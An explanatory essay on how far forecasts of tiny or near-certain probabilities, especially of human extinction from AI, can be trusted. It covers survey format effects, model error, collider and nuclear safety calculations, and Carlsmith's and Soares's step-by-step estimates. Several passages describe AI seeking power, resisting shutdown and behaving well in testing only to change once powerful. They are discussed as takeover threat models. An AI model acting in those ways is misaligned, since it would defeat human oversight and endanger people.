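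High probabilities may deserve more suspicion than low ones. Friedman's officials were off by 33 percentage points when they said 90%, but by 22 when they said 10%, and he concludes that they were especially prone to believe false statements. This may not count more against predictions of doom than against predictions of safety, because a low estimate of extinction is also a high estimate of survival. Someone asked "Will humanity survive?" may be just as ready to agree as someone asked "Will AI kill everyone?"

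Optimists and pessimists about AI both lack the regular feedback that weather forecasters get, and practice on other subjects may help only a little. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, Tetlock said that training people to judge poker hands well improves their judgment of other things only modestly. He also warned against letting justified scepticism about experts turn into "know-nothingism". The proliferation specialists he studied support that warning. Although they worked quickly and used a crude scale, 25 years later they had still done better than the other participants.

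## Can anyone judge a probability far below one percent?

We can learn little about very small probabilities from studies of near-certain judgments. Tetlock's experts answered on a ten-point scale, and the Good Judgment tournament left out questions about events that looked less than 10% likely, so neither could test whether people can tell one chance in a thousand from one in a million. People who think AI extinction is unlikely disagree mostly about probabilities that small. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks, the highest superforecaster estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate.

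A very small probability can be well founded if it is based on a record of past events or on known rules. ScienceAlert reports that the French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti used the Moon's record of impacts to estimate the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity in the next century, and got about 1 in 300 million. Anyone can work out the odds of winning a lottery from its rules. AI extinction has no comparable record or rules, so a person who calls it a one-in-a-million risk may just be putting a number on a strong feeling that it won't happen.

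The same feeling that something is very unlikely can produce very different numbers. PauseAI summarizes Yann LeCun's view as "less likely than an asteroid". If that refers to an asteroid big enough to kill everyone, it implies a probability below 1 in 300 million for the next century. The 0.01% in the published lists is 30,000 times higher.

### Errors near zero

When the true probability is close to zero, an estimate has far more room to be too high than too low. If the right answer is 0.001%, someone can overshoot by many percentage points but can undershoot by only a thousandth of one. Jonathan Baron and colleagues named this the end-of-scale effect in 2014, according to *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*. This effect makes the average estimate of a rare event too high even if nobody has a motive to exaggerate.

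Suppose 100 people estimate a risk whose true chance is 1 in 100,000. Ninety get it right and ten carelessly say 1%. The average is then about 0.1%, a hundred times too high, and it would hardly change if another ten people wrongly said zero. The median would still be right, but it too would be wrong if most people rounded a tiny chance up to 1%. Asking more people may not fix the average. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that huge errors are common in a large collection of expert forecasts, and used simulated data to show that the average of such numbers may never reach a stable value as more are added.

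About 15% of the outcomes that Tetlock's experts gave little or no chance happened. This seems to contradict the pattern above, but Erev, Wallsten and Budescu showed that random errors can produce both patterns in the same data. A panel's average for AI extinction may therefore be too high while its lowest individual estimates are too low.

Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, draws on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to explain that people usually ignore a very unlikely event but give it too much weight once they are asked to think about it. A survey about human extinction asks people to think about such an event.

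Lack of practice makes such judgments harder, since few everyday decisions depend on whether a risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, recalled a podcast with Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. A New York Times journalist asked her how likely AI was to cause human extinction, and Khan said she had to be an optimist. Asked whether that meant zero, she answered, in Karger's paraphrase, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%."

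### Two percent or one in 30 million

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Institute asked 912 college graduates some of the same questions. Bridget Williams, who wrote about the project with the Institute, says the graduates were largely from the UK and US. They answered in percentages, and their median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the medians of the superforecasters and the experts.

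The researchers then gave members of the same group a different form. It listed ten events with their probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

| Group | Answer format | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | Extinction through AI by 2100 |
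|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | Percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public | Percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public | Odds, with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

On the new form, the public's median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 fell by a factor of 600,000. The median respondent thought extinction was less likely than a random baby becoming president.

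Karger's explanation is that people overstate small risks when they answer in percentages. He thinks most people can't readily tell 2% from 1 in 300,000, and that examples help them express how unlikely they think something is. The percentage survey gives this some support. The public's median for extinction through nuclear war was 1% by both 2030 and 2050, although the later date allows more than three times as long for a war. Many people were probably using 1% to mean "unlikely". But they were able to give lower numbers, since the public's median for extinction through AI by 2030 was 0.001%.

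The examples may also have pushed the answers down. A person who has just read about lightning strikes and newborns who become president may conclude that the researchers expect odds of one in millions. When the Institute tested this by removing the least likely examples, several participants chose the lowest probability that remained. For them, "1 in X" meant "as unlikely as anything you've mentioned", so the researchers' choice of examples determined the number they gave. Karger admitted he wasn't sure how to interpret those answers.

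The original comparison changed both the format and the examples, so it can't separate their effects. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) describes three experiments that help to separate them. Participants estimated the likelihood of hazards on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000", with or without a list of other risks for comparison. The scale strongly affected the estimates, and seeing the comparison risks did not reduce that effect. Seeing them did reduce gross overestimates of rare events, and it changed estimates of more common hazards less.

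Both explanations are therefore probably partly right. Pighin and colleagues (2023) review evidence that people perceive a chance as larger when they read it as "1 in 27" than as "3.7%", so the format alone could lower the answers. Someone who wants to convey a tiny chance may be content with 0.1% but feel that 1 in 1,000 sounds alarming, and so write 1 in a million instead.

Researchers can look up the right answers for ordinary hazards and see that the examples helped. They can't do this for AI extinction, so a fall from 2% to 1 in 30 million could be a correction or a new mistake. Neither number is good evidence of what the public believes, and anyone who quotes the 2% as public opinion should mention the other figure too.

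By September 2024, when Karger gave the interview, the Institute had not tried the odds form on experts or superforecasters. Both groups are probably less sensitive to the format, because many of the experts had already thought the question through and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. But even a small fraction of the effect on the public would matter. If the odds form lowered the superforecasters' median by a factor of 600, instead of the public's 600,000, their 0.38% would become about 1 in 160,000.

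### How many quiet cases a test needs

Checking a small probability against experience takes a great many cases. If an event has probability p in each of n independent cases, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for years without nuclear war. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, we need enough comparable cases without an event that this chance would be under 5% if p were 1%. That takes about 300 cases, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. Showing that p is below 0.1% takes about 3,000, and showing that it is below 1 in 30 million takes about 90 million.

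Even 300 cases would often not be enough. If the true rate were 0.1%, there would be a 26% chance of at least one event in 300, and the researchers would then need more cases to show that the rate was below 1%. If all 344 questions in the Good Judgment data had concerned similar rare events, and none had happened, the data would have been barely enough to show that the rate was below 1%.

We can learn more from the history of our species, one of the few records that is long enough. *Homo sapiens* has survived for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If the risk was constant, and if Thomas is right that our own survival counts as ordinary evidence, the chance of extinction from natural causes is less than about 0.1% per century. But nobody built a superintelligence during that time, so we can't use this record to estimate the risk from AI.

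Tournaments also give forecasters little reason to care whether a risk is 1% or 0.1%. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for stating the wrong probability is the square of the error. If the true chance is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% has an expected penalty of only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, per question. That is less than the 0.0001 penalty for saying 51% when the truth is 50%. A participant who wants to win should therefore work on questions near 50% instead of correcting the tenfold error.

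The logarithmic score penalizes the same tenfold error more heavily, by an average of 0.0067 per question, which is about the penalty for saying 56% when the truth is 50%. But the worse forecaster could easily win a tournament of ordinary length by luck. On each question where nothing happens, the forecaster who correctly says 0.1% gains a tiny lead over the one who says 1%. A single event cancels the lead from about 250 such questions.

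Forecasters' fine distinctions sometimes carry real information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to the coarse categories that everyday words such as "likely" express, and the forecasts became less accurate. But those forecasts came from tournament questions, most of them far from the extremes, and learning to tell 60% from 65% does not train forecasters to tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million.

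### Better ways to ask

Several methods might produce better estimates of small probabilities, but few have been properly tested. The simplest is to compare the unknown risk with known ones. Karger tried this on Rodriguez during the interview. She first guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. When Karger told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 that he thought correct. The comparison improved her estimate by raising it, so examples of rare events don't always lower people's estimates. But this was only one person answering one question, and Rodriguez knew something about bees and lightning.

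Pavel Atanasov, who works with the Institute, was leading a larger experiment on low and middling probabilities at the time. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others, though Karger didn't know whether this would hold up. Karger hoped to start with questions that have good data, such as deaths from lightning this year, and work up to less certain ones, such as deaths from lightning in fifty years. Forecasters can still base an answer to the second question on a known frequency, even if technology changes it. They have no such frequency for AI extinction, and Karger conceded that getting from the lightning questions to that one would be very hard.

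A logarithmic scale makes differences between tiny probabilities visible. *The Improbability Scale* proposes one that counts powers of ten, IS = −log₁₀(p), and marks it with familiar events. Being struck by lightning in a given year scores 5.4, a royal flush on the next deal of five cards 5.8 and the Powerball jackpot 8.1. The public's two medians for AI extinction would score 1.7 and 7.5. Stan Pinsent, commenting on Morris's post, suggested having respondents first choose between ranges such as 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 and 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then narrow down their answer. This would stop them from treating 1% as the bottom of the scale, but they would still need a reason to choose one range over another.

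Forecasters can also break the event into parts. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, pointed out that the tournament counted humanity as extinct only if fewer than 5,000 people survived, a loss of 99.99994% of the population. A disaster that killed 99% would leave about 80 million people alive. Grilo suspected that many forecasters were picturing something closer to a 99% loss, and that they would give much lower probabilities if asked to estimate each stage separately.

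They probably would, but the low number may come from the method itself. If a person never gives any step less than 1%, a single-step estimate can't fall below 1%, but three steps multiplied together can yield one in a million. Listing ten separate routes to extinction and giving each 1% instead yields a total of nearly 10%. John Mueller listed 20 hurdles for nuclear terrorists and Michael Levi listed ten, which showed how much the choice of steps matters. A long chain of steps can also produce a probability much smaller than the chance that the argument itself is flawed. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives this as a reason to distrust such a result.

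Breaking up the problem may be more useful for finding out what would change a forecaster's mind. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions about events that would shift their estimates of AI risk. Karger described a similar exercise with a group of sceptics who put the risk from AI by 2100 at 0.1%. They said they would raise this to 1% if an independent evaluator concluded by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They gave such a finding about a 1% chance, so to be consistent they should lower their estimate only to 0.09% if it doesn't happen. People who already think a risk is very small may therefore hardly change their estimate after years of reassuring news, even though one bad surprise could raise it tenfold.

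Forecasting smaller harms first gives quicker feedback. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments suit extinction badly because results come slowly and it is hard to find nearer events that stand in for the distant one. The 2022 tournament did include some nearer events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both experts and superforecasters expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030. These forecasts can be checked soon. But 10,000 deaths are about one eight-hundred-thousandth of humanity, and someone who is good at predicting epidemics of that size may still have no idea how likely an epidemic is to kill everyone.

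For questions about 2100, the Institute also tried rewarding people for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. It separately tested this kind of reward on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would soon have answers. A third had no incentive to be accurate, a third earned money for accuracy and a third earned money for matching superforecasters' predictions. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid group. This shows that rewarding people for matching superforecasters can improve accuracy before the outcome is known, provided the superforecasters are good at the question. If superforecasters are wrong about tiny probabilities, this method rewards everyone else for copying the mistake.

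Forecasters can test small probabilities more directly when they can measure how close an event came to happening. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this for harmful answers from AI models. The researchers measured how likely each query in a small set was to produce a particular harmful output, then extrapolated from the most dangerous queries to the worse ones expected in a much larger set. Even when none of the 100 to 1,000 queries in a set crossed a chosen danger level, they could predict how often later queries would cross it. They succeeded because they could measure how close each query came and then check the forecast against thousands more. Historians have no such measure for Petrov's false alarm or the Cuban missile crisis, and there isn't yet even an agreed list of near misses for AI extinction.

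Morris listed two other tests that the Institute planned for its best forecasters. One would check whether their judgments of very small probabilities contradict each other. The other would check whether they are accurate in simulated worlds, where researchers can know the true answer. Researchers can run a simulation as many times as it takes for rare events to occur, which solves the problem of sample size, but its designers decide what can go wrong in it.

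By 2026 the Institute had built such a simulation, but to test AI models. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) used it to study forecasts of quantities that grow at an accelerating rate and may suddenly change course, as epidemics and financial bubbles do. The more capable models gave worse forecasts of the range of possible outcomes. People may not share this weakness, but it is a reason to doubt that skill on ordinary questions carries over to extreme ones. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which reports on the human tournament, also acknowledges limits on what even skilled forecasters can achieve with rare or unprecedented events.

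## Can an argument justify a probability near zero or one?

People who put the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a million, or at 99%, have no record of similar cases to draw on, so they rely on an argument. Even a good argument that an event is nearly impossible or nearly certain can be wrong, and the chance of that is often much larger than the small probability the argument produces. The possibility that the argument or model behind a probability is mistaken is called model error.

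### Allowing for a flaw

Ord and colleagues express the problem in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety report usually gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The formula also requires P(not A), the probability that the argument is flawed, and P(X|not A), the probability of the catastrophe if it is flawed.

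Suppose a physicist calculates that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is seriously flawed, and a 1% risk of disaster if it is, the risk of disaster from a flawed calculation is 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. The physicist's one in a billion adds almost nothing to this, so the total risk is also about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the physicist's figure. The total would be about the same if the physicist had calculated a risk of one in a trillion. Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for both the chance of a flaw and the risk of disaster given a flaw, and get a total of about one in a million.

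The same formula lowers very high probabilities. If an argument implies a 99% chance of disaster, but has a 15% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 10% if it were flawed, the total probability is 0.99 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15, or about 86%. The odds of disaster fall from 99:1 to about 6:1. If the argument had implied 99.99%, the total would have been 86.5%, less than one percentage point higher.

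A high estimate depends heavily on what would happen if the argument failed. Someone may have one main argument for disaster and still think disaster 95% likely without it, because so many other things could go wrong. With the same 15% chance of a flaw, that person ends up at 98%. To bring down Eliezer Yudkowsky's 99.5%, a critic therefore has to explain both why he might be mistaken and why people would probably survive if he were.

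The same test applies to low estimates of AI risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) recalls a conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025 in which his main argument was roughly that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now counts his arguments from that time among those that occur to people first and have well-known replies, though he is still unsure how worried to be. Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure that such an argument is sound, and would put the risk at 0.01% if it is and 5% if it isn't. The sceptic's overall probability should be about 0.5%, which is fifty times the 0.01% estimate.

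To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues start with retractions, which are only a rough guide. Biomedical journals retract about 6 papers in 100,000, but one statistical model estimates that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate is probably even higher. But a paper can contain an error and still reach the right conclusion, and biomedicine may be more prone to error than physics.

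An argument can fail in its underlying theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside. Rechecking his arithmetic would not have exposed the error. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones, a mistake that rechecking the calculations would have caught.

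The formula also applies to Ord and colleagues' own argument, as they admit. Someone who is 90% sure that they are wrong, and that safety reports should be taken at face value, should still raise a reported risk of one in a billion to about one in ten million. The other 10% goes to a risk of one in a million, which contributes one in ten million to the total, far more than the reported figure.

### How confident calculations have fared

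The Space Shuttle flew often enough to test two competing estimates of its risk of catastrophic failure. Price (2023) reports in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that NASA's managers told investigators of the 1986 Challenger disaster that they aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000. The engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100 launches. The Shuttle flew 135 times, and two of those flights, Challenger's last and Columbia's in 2003, killed their crews. The chance of losing two or more Shuttles in that many flights would have been less than one in a million at the managers' figure and 39% at the engineers'.

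Although a target is different from a forecast, Feynman took 1 in 100,000 to be what the managers believed. The managers also had good reason to doubt that figure. Six months before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals that failed, had warned of a catastrophe. The evening before the launch, they argued for hours against flying in the cold, until Thiokol's managers gave in to pressure from NASA and overruled them.

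Nuclear engineers used a more careful method and had a better record. In 1975 a large American study led by Norman Rasmussen estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts along many possible accident sequences. A 1978 review found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty of its results, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. American reactors have now run for more than 4,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one meltdown over that period was about one in five, so the accident is only weak evidence that the rate was too low.

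In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the nitrogen in the air and burn up the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, and the first test, in July 1945, did not ignite the atmosphere. A fuller report by Teller and two colleagues in 1946 reached the same conclusion but recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

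The second calculation was for Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested on 1 March 1954. Its designers at Los Alamos predicted an explosion equivalent to 4 to 8 megatons of TNT, and it produced 15. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers understood the theory but had left the reactions of lithium-7 out of their model, and these supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The designers left out the lithium-7 reactions even though Los Alamos had some of the best physicists in the world, who knew how much was at stake. The atmosphere calculation was easier in one respect, because it only had to show that losses exceeded gains, while the Bravo designers had to predict the size of an explosion.

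The smallest probabilities of all come from safety studies of particle colliders. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists considered whether it could create "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself. In 1999 one group put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated. An error would have left their figure unsupported, though it would not have meant that the collider would destroy the Earth.

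Five years after the collider opened, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that its safety case had relied on the Earth's survival without allowing for the anthropic shadow. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues call the omission a significant flaw that experts had missed. But if Thomas's reply to the anthropic shadow is right, it may not have been a flaw. Experts can disagree even about whether an argument contains a mistake, which makes its chance of being wrong hard to estimate.

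*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva. Even if the chance of a flaw in his reasoning were one in a million, and the risk of disaster given a flaw were also one in a million, the total would be 10⁻¹², which is still very small but 10²⁸ times his figure.

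These cases show that experts have missed serious errors in calculations even when lives depended on the answer. But like the famous Cold War predictions, they aren't a fair sample, so we can't use them to estimate what fraction of expert calculations are wrong.

### When a tiny probability is justified

Long natural exposure can justify a very small probability. Cosmic rays, often with far more energy than any collider can produce, have struck the Moon and the stars for billions of years without destroying them. We can use this evidence without a complete theory of strange matter, as long as the natural collisions resemble the artificial ones. But anything a cosmic ray creates by hitting the Moon flies off at great speed, while a head-on collision in a machine could leave something moving slowly enough to interact with the Earth. The 1999 group had to allow for this difference, which is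 partly why their argument became so long.

Several independent arguments can also justify more confidence than any one of them alone. Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three reasons not to fear black holes from the CERN machine. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that destroyed planets or stars. If they were stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument has a 1% chance of failing and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. If they all depend on the same assumption, which might be mistaken, that chance could be close to 1%.

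Ignorance about an event is not by itself a reason to give it a probability of several percent. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal imagines asking a friend who knows little about volcanoes for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption within 50 years. The friend says 5% to be modest, but the best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Sometimes a low probability needs no elaborate argument. For example, nobody needs data to be very sure that Vladimir Putin won't die next year by slipping on a banana peel.

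AI extinction is unlike the banana peel because many researchers, including some who build AI systems, have described ways it could happen. A sceptic can still defend a low probability by showing that these scenarios are implausible. But to justify a probability below one in ten thousand, the sceptic would have to be very sure that they are implausible and also think the risk would be small even if that judgement were wrong.

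### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known attempt to calculate the risk from AI step by step is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability that, by 2070, AI systems would seize power from humanity and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He divided the event into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Nate Soares replied with his own numbers in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

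| Step | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is very capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
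| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Soares's total is more than 13 times Carlsmith's, although they never differ by more than a factor of 2.4 on any single step. A reader could find both sets of answers in the table fairly reasonable without realizing that one implies probable survival and the other probable disaster.

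The largest disagreements are about the third and fifth steps. On the third, Carlsmith thinks that developers will find many problems in testing, and that training strongly against visible attempts to gain power may help a lot. Soares thinks that making a system defer to people "all the way down" would require a mastery of its internal workings that nobody is close to having. On the fifth, Carlsmith thinks a trillion-dollar disaster might frighten governments into acting, and he points to the reaction against nuclear power after Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Soares expects few such warnings, because an AI able to do that much damage will usually be able to kill everyone. He thinks governments would waste any warnings they got, and he cites their response to the coronavirus.

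Carlsmith was unsure of his 5% estimate. When he put low and high values into every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also called the 5% a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. For example, somebody without a strong incentive might build a dangerous system out of curiosity. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to over 10%. Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that his own numbers for the six steps gave 3%, or about 4% after he reconsidered one of them.

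The likelihood of the first step has probably changed most since 2021. Someone who is now certain that such AI will be possible by 2070, and who accepts Carlsmith's other five numbers, would divide his total by 0.65 and get about 8%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky had objected to this kind of calculation five years before Carlsmith's report. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to 1.6%. By early 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

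Yudkowsky called Silver's mistake the multiple-stage fallacy and identified three errors that often contribute to it. People forget to assume that the earlier stages have succeeded, or can't imagine how much that would change their minds. They also overlook other ways to reach the same result. Finally, they avoid probabilities close to 100%, so each added stage lowers the final probability.

The first error can be very large when one hidden fact affects every stage. Suppose that in 2015 there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 95% chance of passing each of six stages, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, with a 40% chance of passing each. The probability of passing any single stage, without knowing the results of the others, is then 51%, and 0.51⁶ is 1.8%. But the correct probability of passing all six is 0.2 × 0.95⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶, or 15%. After four successes,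 the chance of two more is 82%, because the early victories would have shown that he was probably a strong candidate.

Soares applied the objection to Carlsmith. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain by giving each of n steps about 50% will get an answer of about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares's own answer changed with the number of steps. He got 69% from the six steps in the table and 77% from a version with three. Carlsmith got about 5% from both, though he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of six steps.

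Multiplying probabilities is still correct when every step is necessary and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Carlsmith gave Soares the example of being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Nobody should raise that probability for fear of the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate for cryonics Yudkowsky had criticized, replied that he had used conditional probabilities all along and wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. In the discussion that followed, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project recalled that its top forecasters had used the method all the time.

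People also make the opposite mistake. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) discusses the claim that people fail to multiply probabilities along a chain of independent events. Suppose a burglar has a 90% chance of opening each of ten locks, and opening one doesn't change the chance of opening the next. The chance of opening all ten is only 35%, so someone who looked at the 90% and guessed that the burglar would probably open them all would be wrong.

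### Bates's 1.6%

A low estimate can also come from how an analyst averages other people's answers. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates (2022) surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk about six steps adapted from Carlsmith's. Respondents assumed that somebody would build artificial general intelligence, with no deadline, and the question left out disasters that people cause on purpose. The average answers to the six steps multiply to 18.7%, but Bates's headline figure is 1.6%.

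Bates got the lower figure by simulation. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together, repeating this 5,000 times. One very low answer can bring the product close to zero, and no other answer can make up for it because probabilities can't exceed 100%. As a result, more than half of the simulated risks were below 3%, while about one in twenty was 50% or higher.

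To summarize these results in one number, Bates used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low results much more influence than an ordinary average does. The geometric mean of a 50% risk and a 0.01% risk is about 1%. But if you know that one of those two risks is the true one and have no idea which, your probability of disaster should be about 25%, because you are equally likely to face a 50% risk or almost none. By the same reasoning, the best overall probability from Bates's simulation is the ordinary average of the results, nearly 10%. Bates cautions against relying on any single number and thinks the spread of risks matters more.

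Picking each answer from a different person also hides disagreement between people who are consistently optimistic or pessimistic. If an optimist gives each of six steps 20% and a pessimist gives each 95%, their totals are 0.006% and 74%, which average 37%. Picking each answer at random from one of the two lowers the average total to 3.6%. That would make sense if the pessimist were as likely to be wrong about one step as about any other. But if the pessimist is right about how hard it is to control AI, several steps probably become likelier at once. When Bates kept each respondent's six answers together, the ordinary average rose to about 17%.

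The survey also provides a small test of Yudkowsky's objection, because respondents estimated the overall risk directly as well as in steps. The average direct estimate was 23.2%, against 18.7% from the steps. Among the 14 people who considered themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Dividing up the question lowered the estimate by a fifth to a quarter, much less than the difference between Carlsmith and Soares. But the respondents answered both versions in one sitting and may have tried to make their answers match.

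### Every step or any route

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that disaster is the default outcome of building superintelligence. In their view, developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so the systems acquire goals that nobody chose. If a system far more capable than people pursued almost any such goal, they argue, it would use up what people need to live. They add that humanity would have to succeed on the first try, since a failure would leave nobody to try again.

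An argument can become much stronger if any one of several conditions is enough. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), an essay from the institute that Yudkowsky founded, uses this reasoning to explain why AI could quickly overtake people. For instance, an advantage in either speed or mathematical ability could be enough. The table shows how much difference this makes with six independent, equally likely conditions.

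| Probability of each condition | Disaster needs all six | Disaster needs any one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0001% | 47% |
| 30% | 0.07% | 88% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| 90% | 53% | 99.9999% |

Two people who know the same things about AI and agree that each condition has a 50% chance can therefore end up at 1.6% and 98.4%. They disagree only about whether disaster requires all of the conditions or just one.

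Soares reverses Carlsmith's argument by listing what survival requires. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 more years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. He gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, as an illustration rather than his own estimates, so the chance of having all three is 22.5%. Requiring several conditions to hold together makes survival look unlikely here, just as it made disaster look unlikely in Carlsmith's list.

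Carlsmith replies that the result depends mostly on whether survival requires all three. For example, a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem, or people might survive even if AI arrived sooner. The formula for model error can include this doubt if A is the claim that all three are necessary. If A is true, the chance of disaster is 77.5%. If A has a 50% chance of being true, and the risk is 20% if A is false, the total risk is about 49%.

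*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that a long list of routes to disaster can exaggerate the danger, just as a long list of steps can understate it. Suppose there are ten routes, each with a 20% chance of leading to disaster. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does is 89%. But they may all depend on whether AI is hard to control. If there is a 25% chance that it is, and each route then has an 80% chance of leading to disaster, each still has a 20% chance overall. The chance that at least one leads to disaster is now only about 25%, because none does if AI is easy to control.

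A common cause therefore raises Trump's chance of passing every stage and lowers the chance that at least one of ten routes leads to disaster, which moves both totals away from the extremes. The criticism that Carlsmith treats his steps as too independent may also apply to a list of routes to doom.

Calling disaster the default also assumes that the goals AI systems acquire will usually be dangerous. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to mathematical results that are supposed to show that AI systems with a wide variety of goals would seek power, including a 2015 result by Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Even a correct theorem describes real AI only if real systems satisfy its assumptions. The designers of Castle Bravo got this kind of modelling question wrong. Developers also train and test systems and discard many that behave badly, so they don't pick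 goals at random.

Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a capable system could behave well in testing and change once it had the power to win. Carlsmith doubts that there will be a single moment when this happens. He expects developers to use AI in limited settings first, learn what goes wrong and withdraw systems that cause trouble, so he finds talk of a "big red deploy button" misleading. Soares himself left some room for doubt in 2021. In his three-step version, he gave a 95% chance that safe AI would be much harder to build than unsafe AI that looked attractive, and a 95% chance that the unsafe systems would then cause a catastrophe. Together these give a 90% chance of disaster, or odds of 9 to 1, if such AI became possible by 2070. Going from there to Yudkowsky's 99.5% would take evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by 22.

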